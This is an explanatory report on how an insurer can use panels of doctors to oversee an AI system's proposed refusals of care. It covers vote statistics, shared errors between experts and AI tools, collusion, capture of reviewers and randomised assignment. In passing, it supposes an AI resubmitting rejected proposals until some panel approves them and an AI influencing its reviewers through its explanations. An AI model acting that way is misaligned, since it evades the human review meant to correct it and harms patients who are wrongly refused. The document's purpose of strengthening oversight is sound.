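Ties arise when an expert drops out or says the file is insufficient. If two doctors say "necessary" and two equally accurate ones say "unnecessary", their votes cancel out. The insurer should ask a fifth doctor, without revealing the tie. If nobody is available in time, the system should take the preset safe action. Letting the AI break the tie would give it a decision that the insurer had reserved for people.

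If several doctors say that the file is insufficient, the insurer needs the missing scan or letter rather than more votes. A panel that votes without it may only be guessing, even if a large majority agrees.

A vote count also shows how much to trust the result. If doctors judge independently and are each right 80% of the time, a majority of one vote is right only 80% of the time, while a 4–1 majority is right 98.5% of the time. After a close vote, the insurer can choose a smaller or reversible step, such as approving six weeks of a therapy instead of a year.

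The record should include the dissenting doctor's reasons as well as the vote. If appeals or later test results show that lone dissenters are right in 10% of 4–1 cases instead of 1.5%, the doctors are less accurate or less independent than the insurer assumed. The insurer should not drop reviewers merely because they often disagree with colleagues. Their scores on closed files show whether they are careless or notice things others miss.

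### When the panel and the AI disagree

Suppose again that 150 of 1,000 proposed refusals are wrong, and that the doctors' errors are independent of the AI's. A three-doctor panel would then vote as follows.

| Panel's vote on the AI's proposal | Cases | How often the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 in favour | 436 | 99.7% |
| 2–1 in favour | 341 | 95.8% |
| 2–1 against | 139 | 58.6% |
| 3–0 against | 84 | 8.1% |

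When a unanimous panel contradicts the AI, the panel is nearly always right, so the system should use the panel's answer. The AI was wrong in 77 of these 84 cases, which also makes them the best ones to study for flaws in the system.

The 2–1 votes against the AI are harder to decide. If the AI is right 85% of the time on exactly this kind of case, it is right in more than half of these disputes, which would favor giving it a vote. But if its accuracy fell to 70%, for example on a new drug, it would be right in only 37% of them. The insurer consults experts largely because it does not know the AI's accuracy on such cases. In California, software also may not deny care on medical grounds, so the AI's vote could never turn an approval into a refusal.

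Additional doctors can settle these disputes better than the AI can. If two more review each of the 139 cases and the majority of all five decides, mistakes fall from 82 to 32. The extra fees are about 28,000 euros, and avoiding those mistakes is worth about a million euros.

A rule for adding experts must treat both answers alike, so the insurer should also send the 341 cases that split 2–1 in the AI's favour to two more doctors. In these cases, total mistakes would rise from 14 to 18, but wrongful refusals would fall from 14 to 5. This is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval.

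The AI must also not be able to resubmit a rejected proposal until a panel accepts it. Under the majority rule, a panel of three approves a bad action 10.4% of the time. If the AI could try three separate panels, the chance that at least one would approve it would rise to 28%. A proposal should go back to experts only if the file contains new evidence. The new panel should then judge the whole file and see the earlier verdict only after it has answered.

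## Errors that experts share

If three doctors each err on 20% of files, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on about one file in 125. But if all three learned the same outdated guideline, they can all be wrong on every file it covers. The insurer therefore needs to know how often its doctors err on the same files, as well as how often each doctor errs.

Experts can make the same error for several reasons. Doctors who trained at the same hospital may have learned the same rule of thumb. Doctors from different hospitals may rely on the same clinical trial, and if it overstated a drug's benefit, they will all expect too much of the drug. A briefing that omits a test result misleads everyone who reads it. In a discussion, one doctor's misreading can spread to the others. An AI tool that they all use can also mislead them, either by leaving out facts or by suggesting a wrong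 answer.

The cause determines the remedy, since keeping doctors apart prevents only the mistakes that spread between them.

### Dependence in real expert panels

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert aggregation with dependence*, looked for shared errors in 28 expert panels from studies by Delft University of Technology. For each seed question, they recorded whether each expert's median estimate was above or below the true value. They compared the patterns with what independent experts would produce, allowing for each expert's tendency to guess high or low. The test rejected independence at the 5% level in about half of the panels.

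In a panel of eight experts who estimated how released material disperses, all eight medians were below the true value on 8 of the 23 questions. If the experts' errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one question. The directions of their errors had an average correlation of 0.55. If the sizes of their errors were as closely related, the panel was equivalent to only about 1.6 independent experts.

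Kallen and Cooke remark that rejecting independence in half the panels may be weaker evidence of dependence than many would have expected. But they noticed that the panels that failed the test tended to have many seed questions. In their figures, the test rejected independence in 10 of the 11 panels with at least 19 seed questions, and in only 2 of the 15 with fewer. Short tests probably missed some dependence, so an insurer that finds no significant dependence on ten questions has learned very little.

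Longer tests can mislead too if the questions are related. Suppose the insurer asks how many knee operations each of ten regions carried out last year, and a strike reduced the number everywhere. A single shared mistake will lead all the doctors to guess too high on all ten questions. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) estimates that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo examines calibration scores, but the same caution applies to tests of whether experts err together.

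### Seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how little contact it takes to make people's errors more alike. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. Between answers, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing, depending on the question. They could not talk and earned money only for being close to the truth.

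When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. Even so, the students' confidence rose more than it did when they saw no one else's estimates.

A formula that Lorenz and colleagues use explains how individuals can improve while the group does not:

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity.

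All three terms are squared distances, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose three doctors estimate 40, 60 and 110 when the truth is 100. The average individual error is 1,767 and the diversity is 867, so the error of their average is 900. If each doctor moves halfway towards the group's average of 70, the average individual error falls to 1,117 and the diversity to 217. The doctors are now more accurate on average, but the error of the insurer's combined estimate is still 900.

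The students in Lorenz and colleagues' study exchanged no reasons, and the effects were weaker on easier questions. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of how the first estimates are distributed and how centralised the network between people is, so it can help some groups and harm others.

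### Whether an AI tool makes people err together

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people who used the same AI made different mistakes. In its experiment, 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital classified 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. Some had an AI's assessment of each scan, some had seen such assessments only during a training workshop, some had both and some had neither. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

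The researchers then formed every possible panel of three within each group and took each panel's majority vote. They compared the panels' accuracy with what it would have been if the members had erred independently.

| AI assistance | Individual accuracy | Panel of three | Panel if independent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
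| During the task only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| In both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |

AI assistance during the task raised accuracy and more than halved the gap. Without it, a trainee shared a typical error with 47 of 83 colleagues, compared with 26 when assisted. Some of that drop is to be expected, because people who make fewer mistakes have fewer to share. If errors had been spread randomly across scans, the figures would have been about 27 without AI and 20 with it. The excess over chance therefore fell from about 20 colleagues to about 5, which shows that the trainees' remaining errors were more scattered.

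Trainees who had AI assistance only during the task rejected the AI's answer on about two-thirds of the scans it got wrong. If they had all copied the AI, each trainee and every panel would have been right 83.3% of the time, 9.3 points below the figure for independent members. Their panels were actually right 82.6% of the time, no better than the AI alone. Only trainees who also had AI assistance during training formed panels that clearly beat the AI.

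In a second experiment, trainees who had the AI for 15 scans and then lost it had a gap of 2.6 points on the next 15 scans, compared with 5.2 points for trainees who never had it. But AI assistance given only during training widened the gap slightly in both experiments. An insurer that trains all its doctors on the same AI-annotated files may find that they improve but that their remaining mistakes are more alike.

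Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, also found that three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, tended to make similar errors when predicting the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so together they were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

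The measure probably exaggerates the models' shared mistakes. It subtracts the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast, so two forecasters who sensibly give an event a 60% chance both have an error of 0.6 if it does not happen. Unpredictable events therefore raise the correlation between forecasters' errors, even when the forecasters are good.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had passed to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but most of this was movement towards the truth, and the remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The question remains open because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and nobody recorded which forecasters had used AI.

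These findings are compatible, because a tool can remove shared errors as well as create them. Suppose three doctors would all make the same mistake on 60 of 1,000 files. An AI tool helps them avoid it on 45 of those files but misleads all three on 30 others, so shared mistakes fall from 60 to 45. If it misled them on 60 others, shared mistakes would rise to 75. When AI models are strongly correlated, the main consequence is that consulting a second model will not correct the first one's errors. Whether a panel of experts repeats those errors depends on how often its members follow wrong advice.

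The conditions in the hospital favoured critical use of the AI because the scan stayed visible, the researchers warned that the AI could be wrong, and the best performers won money. A doctor who reads only an AI's summary of a long file cannot check it in the same way. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that an informative AI can also make people's decisions worse through double counting, when they treat its answer as independent evidence although it rests on information they already have. The participants in the hospital were novices, and experienced doctors may have fewer shared errors for an AI to remove.

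### Why different criticisms do not prove independence

Peer review seems to offer reassuring evidence about human experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The researchers paired each criticism with every criticism by another reviewer of the same paper, and counted a match if both made the same point about the same part of the paper. Criticisms matched in 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers, 5.1% of pairs from a human and an AI, and 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers.

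Review length explains part of the difference. Human reviews contained about nine criticisms on average and AI reviews about four, because the researchers capped the AI reviews at five. Two identical lists of nine different criticisms match in 9 of 81 pairs, or 11%, while two identical lists of four match in 25%. By another measure, a second human reviewer also made 25.8% of the first's criticisms.

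More importantly, reviewers who make different criticisms may still make the same errors. Most of the criticisms were correct, so two reviewers with completely different lists may both be right about everything they wrote. The errors that matter most are the flaws that nobody mentions. Two reviewers could raise 18 different valid points and both miss the faulty calculation that undermines the paper. In the insurer's case, two doctors could give different reasons for the same wrongful refusal.

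The study supports adding one AI reviewer to a human panel. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct. A second and third AI add less, because they often repeat the first. To find out whether reviewers miss the same flaws, an organisation has to give them papers or files whose flaws it already knows.

### Measuring dependence from logged cases

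The insurer can measure shared errors with the closed files it already uses to test its doctors, as long as several doctors judge the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a method for panels of language models that works for people too:

1. For each doctor and file, record 1 if the doctor was wrong and 0 if the doctor was right.
2. For each pair of doctors, calculate the correlation between these records. If their error rates are *a* and *b*, and both are wrong on a share *w* of the files, the correlation is *φ* = (*w* − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).
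3. Average *φ* over all pairs and use it to calculate the effective number of experts.
4. Compare the panel's real error rate with the rate for independent doctors, and count the files that everyone got wrong.
5. Shuffle each doctor's errors among files of similar difficulty, thousands of times. If the shuffled records almost never produce such a high average *φ*, neither chance nor the measured difficulty explains it.

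Suppose two doctors each get 40 of 200 files wrong, and both are wrong on 20 of them. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 8. The correlation between their errors is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.375, and five doctors with this average correlation are equivalent to two independent ones. If the five were independent, their majority would be wrong on about 12 of the 200 files, and there would be only a 6% chance that the 200 included a file all five got wrong.

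Step 5 helps find the cause, but the insurer should not subtract the effect of difficulty when it decides how far to trust a majority, because a file hard enough to mislead the whole panel still leads to a wrong decision.

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence followed from the other. Together, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent, and 9% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. The estimate of the effective number of voters stabilized after about 200 items, so that may be a sensible size for the insurer's test.

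Ten human annotators on the same kinds of task were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters. This comparison is biased in people's favor, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said, so an error that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

The log should also show when each doctor saw the AI's answer or a colleague's. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) notes that recording first judgments and the moment of disclosure makes it possible to distinguish errors people already shared from errors they copied. If two doctors' errors have a correlation of 0.1 before they see the AI's answer and 0.4 afterwards, the AI probably caused the increase. If the correlation is 0.4 from the start, the insurer should look at the doctors' training and at the file.

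Most real requests have no known right answer, but experts' votes can still suggest that they share errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calls it a "dissent deficit" when panels split less often than they would if their members erred independently. Three independent doctors who are each right 80% of the time should split on 48% of files, so a rate of 34% would suggest shared errors.

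Easy files also reduce splits, so the insurer has to allow for them. If doctors are right 98% of the time on half the files and 62% on the rest, panels of three split on only 38% of files, even when the doctors err independently on each file. The insurer also can't tell from the split rate how harmful the dependence is. Panels split on about 34% of files if doctors always agree on 30% of files, and also if a fifth of files are misleading, but the panels err on 13.3% of files in the first case and 15.9% in the second.

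### Ways to reduce shared errors

The easiest remedy for shared errors is to have each expert judge separately before seeing anyone else's answer, and the AI can be one of the judges. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared two procedures using over 41,000 human judgments in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. In one, people saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person who had not seen the AI's answer settled any disagreement. The second procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

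Giving experts different evidence can help if it adds information. For example, the insurer could have one doctor call the treating physician while the others work from the file. It should not hide half the file from a doctor merely to make that doctor's errors differ from the others'. Consulting doctors from different specialties, such as a surgeon and a rheumatologist, should help where each specialty teaches its own habits. The experiments above did not test this, so the insurer would have to compare *φ* within and between specialties on its own closed files.

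Independence is worth some loss of individual accuracy. Three fully independent doctors who are each right 77% of the time do about as well as three who are each right 80% of the time but always agree on 30% of files. If the shared errors come from misleading files, the independent doctors would need to be right only 75% of the time to do as well as the other three.

Giving each doctor a different AI model is less promising. The three pairs of models that Kohli found most strongly correlated each combined models from different developers. Choosing the best model from each of the seven developers gave an effective number of 1.9, slightly lower than for all nine models. A different kind of tool, such as a program that checks prescriptions against a list of dangerous combinations, may make errors that are more distinct, but the insurer would need to measure them.

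One panel member can also work without AI. In a panel of three, that doctor cannot outvote two colleagues whom the AI has misled, so the doctor's objection should trigger further review. Suppose the AI is wrong on 150 of 1,000 files, and each assisted doctor independently follows a third of its wrong answers, as the trainees did. Both assisted doctors would then be wrong on about 17 files, and an unassisted doctor who is right 80% of the time would object to about 13 of those. The doctor would also object to some correct decisions, which would then need extra review too. The insurer could rotate the role to compare each doctor's errors with and without the tool.

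### When the panel and the AI share a blind spot

All these remedies fail if the AI and the doctors are wrong about the same thing. Data from Berger and colleagues suggest this is common. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed with it, the second person chose the right answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, chose the right answer only 47% of the time. If human and AI errors were independent, the two figures should be about the same.

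Language models may acquire such blind spots from people. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of events in much the same subject areas as the models later did. The correlation was 0.87, but across only five subject areas. Models also don't share every human error. In EduPanel, the AI found a mistake about DNA replication that all 12 experts had accepted.

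An error that all the experts share makes their votes look more reassuring than they should. If three doctors on a panel make errors independently, they unanimously confirm 436 of 1,000 proposed refusals, and 99.7% of those are right. If 30 of the AI's 150 wrongful refusals rest on a guideline that every doctor misreads in the same way, the panel unanimously confirms 466 refusals, and only 93.4% are right. Those 30 mistakes cost 600,000 euros a month.

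The insurer's other checks can also miss these errors. If the same doctors review the random sample of unflagged cases, they will confirm the AI's mistakes there. An algorithm that learns the AI's accuracy from the doctors' verdicts will count those mistakes as correct and send fewer such cases to experts. Training the AI on the verdicts would reinforce these mistakes.

Detecting a blind spot requires information from outside the AI and the usual panel, such as successful appeals, the later health of patients who paid for a refused treatment themselves, or reviews by specialists who follow another country's guidelines. The record of each case should name the guideline and studies behind the decision. When one of them turns out to be wrong, the insurer can then find and reopen every refusal that relied on it, including the unanimous ones.

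## Collusion among experts and capture by interested parties

A panel of doctors can go wrong because its members misread the same guideline, but also because somebody wants a particular answer or wants to avoid work. A drug maker gains from approvals, an insurer saves money from refusals, and a doctor who gets a fixed fee per file earns more per hour by reading less of each one.

Four kinds of influence threaten a panel:

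1. Experts agree on their answers, for instance when two doctors promise to approve treatment for each other's patients.
2. An expert copies a colleague's answer to save effort, without caring what the answer is.
3. The organisation that deploys the AI influences the experts it selects and pays.
4. The AI influences its reviewers through what it tells them.

Experts who copy one another or agree on what to say are colluding, because they no longer judge separately. Capture is influence over the experts by the deployer, the AI or an outsider such as a drug maker.

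### The damage from one or two members

In the worst case, a panel member votes for the wrong answer every time. The table shows how this affects a majority vote of five doctors when each honest doctor is right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| Members who always vote wrongly | Panel's accuracy | Cost per case (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 1,658 |
| 1 | 81.9% | 4,116 |
| 2 | 51.2% | 10,260 |

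With one such member, the panel costs 4,100 euros per case, slightly more than a single honest doctor. Copying does less harm. If one of the five always copies another, the panel is right in 89.6% of cases, the same as an honest panel of three, so the insurer pays two extra fees without gaining any accuracy.

Interested parties usually want a particular answer, and that answer is sometimes right. Suppose 150 of 1,000 proposed refusals are wrong, and some members of each panel confirm every refusal they see.

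| Members who always confirm | Wrongful refusals sent out | Correct refusals blocked | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 49 | 58 |
| 1 | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| 2 | 73 | 7 | 80 |

One captured panel member triples the number of wrongful refusals, but wrongful approvals fall by more, so the total number of mistakes drops. An insurer that tracks only overall accuracy would think its panels had improved, so it has to count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately.

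Drawing the panel at random makes it harder to control. If 4 of 20 doctors in the pool are captured, a random panel of five has a captured majority 3.2% of the time, whereas a manager who could pick the panels could put three of those four doctors on every panel. But random selection leaves much of the damage, because 47% of panels contain exactly one captured member and 22% contain two. If captured members always vote wrongly, average accuracy is only 76%.

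Giving some experts more weight makes capture easier. When Cooke's performance weights give one expert all the influence, an interested party needs to win over only that person.

### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct test of remedies for capture comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the regulator, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with independent measurements at the same factories. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% exceeded it.

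Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. Auditors risked losing clients if they reported violations and could expect more work if they were known to be lenient.

The researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random:

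1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

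Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms. The factories, mainly the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties, also reduced their emissions.

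The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A factory could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if there were no backchecks, and auditors could still attract clients by being lenient if they weren't randomly assigned, even with backchecks. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison was not part of the randomised design.

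Under the old system, auditors already needed new certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. These safeguards did not prevent widespread false reporting, since every replacement auditor also depended on the factory for work.

Gujarat has used software to assign auditors at random since 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. Neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits which factory. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who do the backchecks could start colluding with the auditors, so random assignment may not be enough in the long run.

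### What the insurer can copy

An insurer that selects its own reviewers can capture them without bribing anyone. Suppose half of the doctors in a large pool each confirm 30% of wrongful refusals and the other half each confirm 10%. Random panels of five, deciding by majority vote, would confirm 5.8% of wrongful refusals. If managers renew only the contracts of doctors who confirm more often, the figure rises to 16.3%, even though every doctor still gives an honest opinion.

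To copy the Gujarat system, insurers could pay a fixed amount per case into a fund run by a regulator or another body that does not profit from refusals. That body would decide which doctors qualify, draw the panels at random and pay the fees from the fund. A company that keeps reviews in-house could give these tasks to a department whose budget doesn't depend on how many requests the company refuses, but that department would still answer to the same directors.

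Backchecks are harder to interpret for doctors than for pollution auditors. An auditor who reports half the measured pollution has probably cheated or been careless, but even an honest doctor is wrong on one file in five, so the insurer needs to look for a pattern across files. If backchecks find 20 wrongful refusals among the files a doctor has judged, an honest doctor would have confirmed about four of them, and ten or more only 0.3% of the time. A doctor who confirms 60% of wrongful refusals would have confirmed at least ten in 87% of cases.

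With 20 doctors, 1,000 proposed refusals a month and backchecks on a fifth of them, it takes about three months to collect 20 wrongful refusals per doctor. Using new panels of five for the backchecks would cost 100,000 euros a month, as much as five wrong decisions. Having one member on every panel who always confirms adds about 18 wrongful refusals a month, so the backchecks would be worth the money if they led to the quick removal of such members, but not if capture were rare and the insurer had no other use for the results.

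### Financial ties on drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug, then makes the final decision itself. Some of those experts have consulted for the drug's maker or own shares in it. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011.

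The odds of voting in the sponsor's favour were 1.49 times as high for members with financial ties only to the sponsor as for members with no ties, and 4.97 times as high for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. If 60% of members without ties supported a drug, these ratios would mean support from about 69% of the first group and 88% of the second. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote detectably differently from members with no ties.

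This study may have found an effect when others had not because its data set was larger. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) reports that a 2009 study for the FDA and an earlier, smaller one found no statistically significant link between ties and votes. However, a link does not show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may hire experts who already think well of their drugs. This distinction matters less to the insurer, since a panel full of such experts would lean towards approval either way.

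Later evidence is mixed. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found a weak tendency for conflicted members to vote for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and the opposite tendency when it used a broader one. It also found that after a law effectively excluded conflicted members, the average expertise of committee members dropped sharply and votes for approval increased. Excluding everyone with ties to a manufacturer can therefore do more harm than the bias it removes, particularly for rare diseases, where most specialists may have such ties.

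The clearest association is between public speakers' financial ties and favourable testimony to the committees. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found that a quarter of public speakers disclosed financial ties, and that those speakers had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. An interested party that can't choose the voters may still influence what they hear. The insurer should therefore apply its conflict-of-interest rules to whoever writes briefings for the panel, as well as to its members.

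### Bribing the supervisor

Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion has three participants: an owner, a worker and a supervisor who monitors the worker for the owner. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something the worker would rather hide, such as how easy the job is, and can conceal this proof but not forge it. The worker will pay for silence up to the amount that disclosure would cost them, so the owner must make disclosure worth at least that much to the supervisor. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the 1985 working-paper version, argues that such collusion can greatly reduce both supervision and communication within an organisation.

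At the insurer, the supervised person might be a manager who earns a 2,000-euro bonus for each AI refusal that survives review. The manager can then offer a doctor up to 2,000 euros, or favours of similar value, to keep quiet about a mistake. To outbid the manager, the insurer would have to pay the doctor at least 2,000 euros for each reported mistake. If doctors report 120 mistakes a month, that costs 240,000 euros.

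This kind of reward works only for evidence that someone else can check, such as a test result the AI overlooked. A medical opinion is easier to make up than evidence of this kind, and a doctor paid 2,000 euros per objection would have reason to object to every refusal. Abolishing the manager's bonus costs less and removes the reason for the bribe.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misreport findings from paying one to stop looking. The second is harder to detect because the supervisor has no findings to hide. A manager who gives doctors two minutes to review a 60-page file could get much the same result without paying them.

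### Experts with opposite biases

Sometimes every available expert has a stake in the answer. Suppose a patient may need anywhere from 0 to 100 sessions of physiotherapy, with each number equally likely, and the physiotherapist always wants 10 more than necessary. If the insurer believes the reported number, the physiotherapist will add 10, and if the insurer subtracts 10 to correct for this, the physiotherapist will add 20.

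The physiotherapist can credibly tell the insurer only whether the patient needs more or fewer than 30 sessions. The insurer then approves 65 or 15, the average need in each range. If the patient needs exactly 30, the physiotherapist wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The physiotherapist prefers 65 for a patient who needs more than 30 and 15 for one who needs fewer, and so has no reason to lie about the range. The insurer learns something, but still approves 65 sessions for a patient who needs 35.

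*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) examines whether consulting a second biased expert helps a decision maker. In the model, both experts know the exact truth and speak one after the other. Adding the second expert always helps when the two have opposite biases, but never when they are biased in the same direction, because the second then has no reason to correct the first's exaggeration. The published version (2001) adds that even experts with opposite biases do not reveal everything if each speaks once, but that they may do so in a longer debate that allows rebuttal.

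Real experts don't know the exact truth, so the insurer can't expect full disclosure, but it can make sure the panel hears from each side. The treating physician usually has reasons to favour treatment, and the AI's explanation gives the case for refusal. After giving their first answers privately, the doctors on the panel could read both arguments and a short reply to each.

However, the opposed experts should not vote. If one member of a panel of five doctors always votes for approval and another always votes for refusal, their votes cancel out and the other three decide. The insurer then pays for five doctors but gets only the accuracy of a three-doctor panel.

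### Deals between reviewers

Large computer science conferences show how collusion can arise among experts who have never met. Reviewers there "bid" for the papers they want to judge, and software uses the bids to make the assignments. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts in which reviewers look for strangers willing to trade favours. Each partner bids for the other's paper and, if assigned it, gives it a high score.

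A deal between two reviewers to inflate their reviews of each other's papers should collapse if they trade only once. Writing an inflated review takes effort and risks a penalty, while the fate of the reviewer's own paper depends on what the partner does. Both can foresee this, so neither should trust the other. The deals become workable because authors see their reviews, conferences recur every few months, and members of the online groups remember who kept their promises.

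Xing and Brian derive the condition under which cooperation can last:

*δ* ≥ (*dπ* + *e*) / *b* + *c* / (*ρb*).

Here *δ* measures how much a reviewer values the next round, taking into account the chance that the deal lasts until then. The benefit of a favourable review is *b*, the chance of detection is *d*, the penalty is *π*, and the effort of writing a convincing false review is *e*. The loss from using up a bid is *c*, and the chance that the bid leads to the desired assignment is *ρ*.

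For example, suppose a favourable review is worth 100 units, the expected penalty is 10, the effort is 40 and the bid is 2, with a 50% chance of assignment. The deal can last if *δ* is at least 0.54. If a language model writes the false review and reduces the effort to 8, the threshold falls to 0.22, so many more deals become workable. If the chance of assignment is then cut to 5%, the threshold rises to 0.58.

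Random assignment also stops colluders from checking on each other. A partner who was not assigned the paper may have bid and lost, or may never have bid. If bids succeed 30% of the time, a partner who always bids as promised will lose three times in a row in about a third of cases. Colluders who ended the deal after three failures would often punish someone who had kept the promise, while those who waited longer would let cheats continue.

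Collusion is hard to detect afterwards. Xing and Brian tested four families of detectors in a simulated conference with 6,000 papers. No detector scored above 0.322 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of colluders caught with the share of accusations that were correct. Collusion pushed out 70 honest papers but hardly changed the average quality of accepted papers, so a conference that looked only at the average would have missed it. The simulation uses some assumed values because conferences do not publish their bidding data.

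*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to randomise reviewer assignments while still taking expertise into account. The organisers set a maximum probability for each pairing of reviewer and paper. An algorithm finds the probabilities that give the best expected match within those limits, then draws an assignment from them. On data reconstructed from a 2018 conference, capping every pairing at 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible match quality. The method can also keep close associates, such as colleagues from the same institution, off the same paper with little further loss of match quality.

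The insurer's doctors do not need to bid, which removes one route to collusion. But some may treat patients whose requests their colleagues on the panel will judge. If each panel is five doctors drawn at random from a pool of 20, a given colleague is on it only 25% of the time and has one vote in five. The insurer should also remove the treating physician's name from the file where possible and keep each doctor's vote secret from the others, so that no doctor can prove they voted as promised.

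Random selection reduces accuracy somewhat if doctors have different strengths. If the best heart specialist is right 90% of the time and the six best average 86%, drawing one reviewer from the six costs an average of 800 euros more per case than always using the best specialist. It makes sense to limit the draw to doctors who have tested well on that type of case, as long as the group is large enough to keep the choice unpredictable.

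### Paying for agreement when nobody knows the truth

Copying to save effort is tempting when nobody will learn whether an answer was right. Peer prediction tries to reward careful, honest answers by comparing them with those of other experts. The original method, proposed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), uses each expert's answer to predict what another expert will say, then pays the first expert according to how good the prediction was.

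Suppose half of all requests are for necessary treatment and two doctors are each independently right 80% of the time. A doctor who judges a treatment necessary should expect the colleague to agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The payment scheme therefore treats the answer "necessary" as a 68% prediction that the colleague will also say "necessary", and the answer "unnecessary" as a 32% prediction that the colleague will say "necessary". It pays the doctor 100 euros × (1 − the squared error of the prediction), using the same idea as the Brier score.

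A doctor who believes the treatment is necessary earns 78.24 euros on average for saying so and 65.28 for saying the opposite, if the other doctor is honest. Honesty by both doctors is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by lying while the other is honest. But if both agree to write "unnecessary" on every file, each earns 89.76 euros without reading anything, which is more than they would earn by working honestly.

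People find such arrangements quickly. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which online workers played a minimal version of the game. They soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more, while people who were simply asked for an answer told the truth more often. But telling the truth took no effort, so the experiment does not show how either approach would work for someone who has to read a long file.

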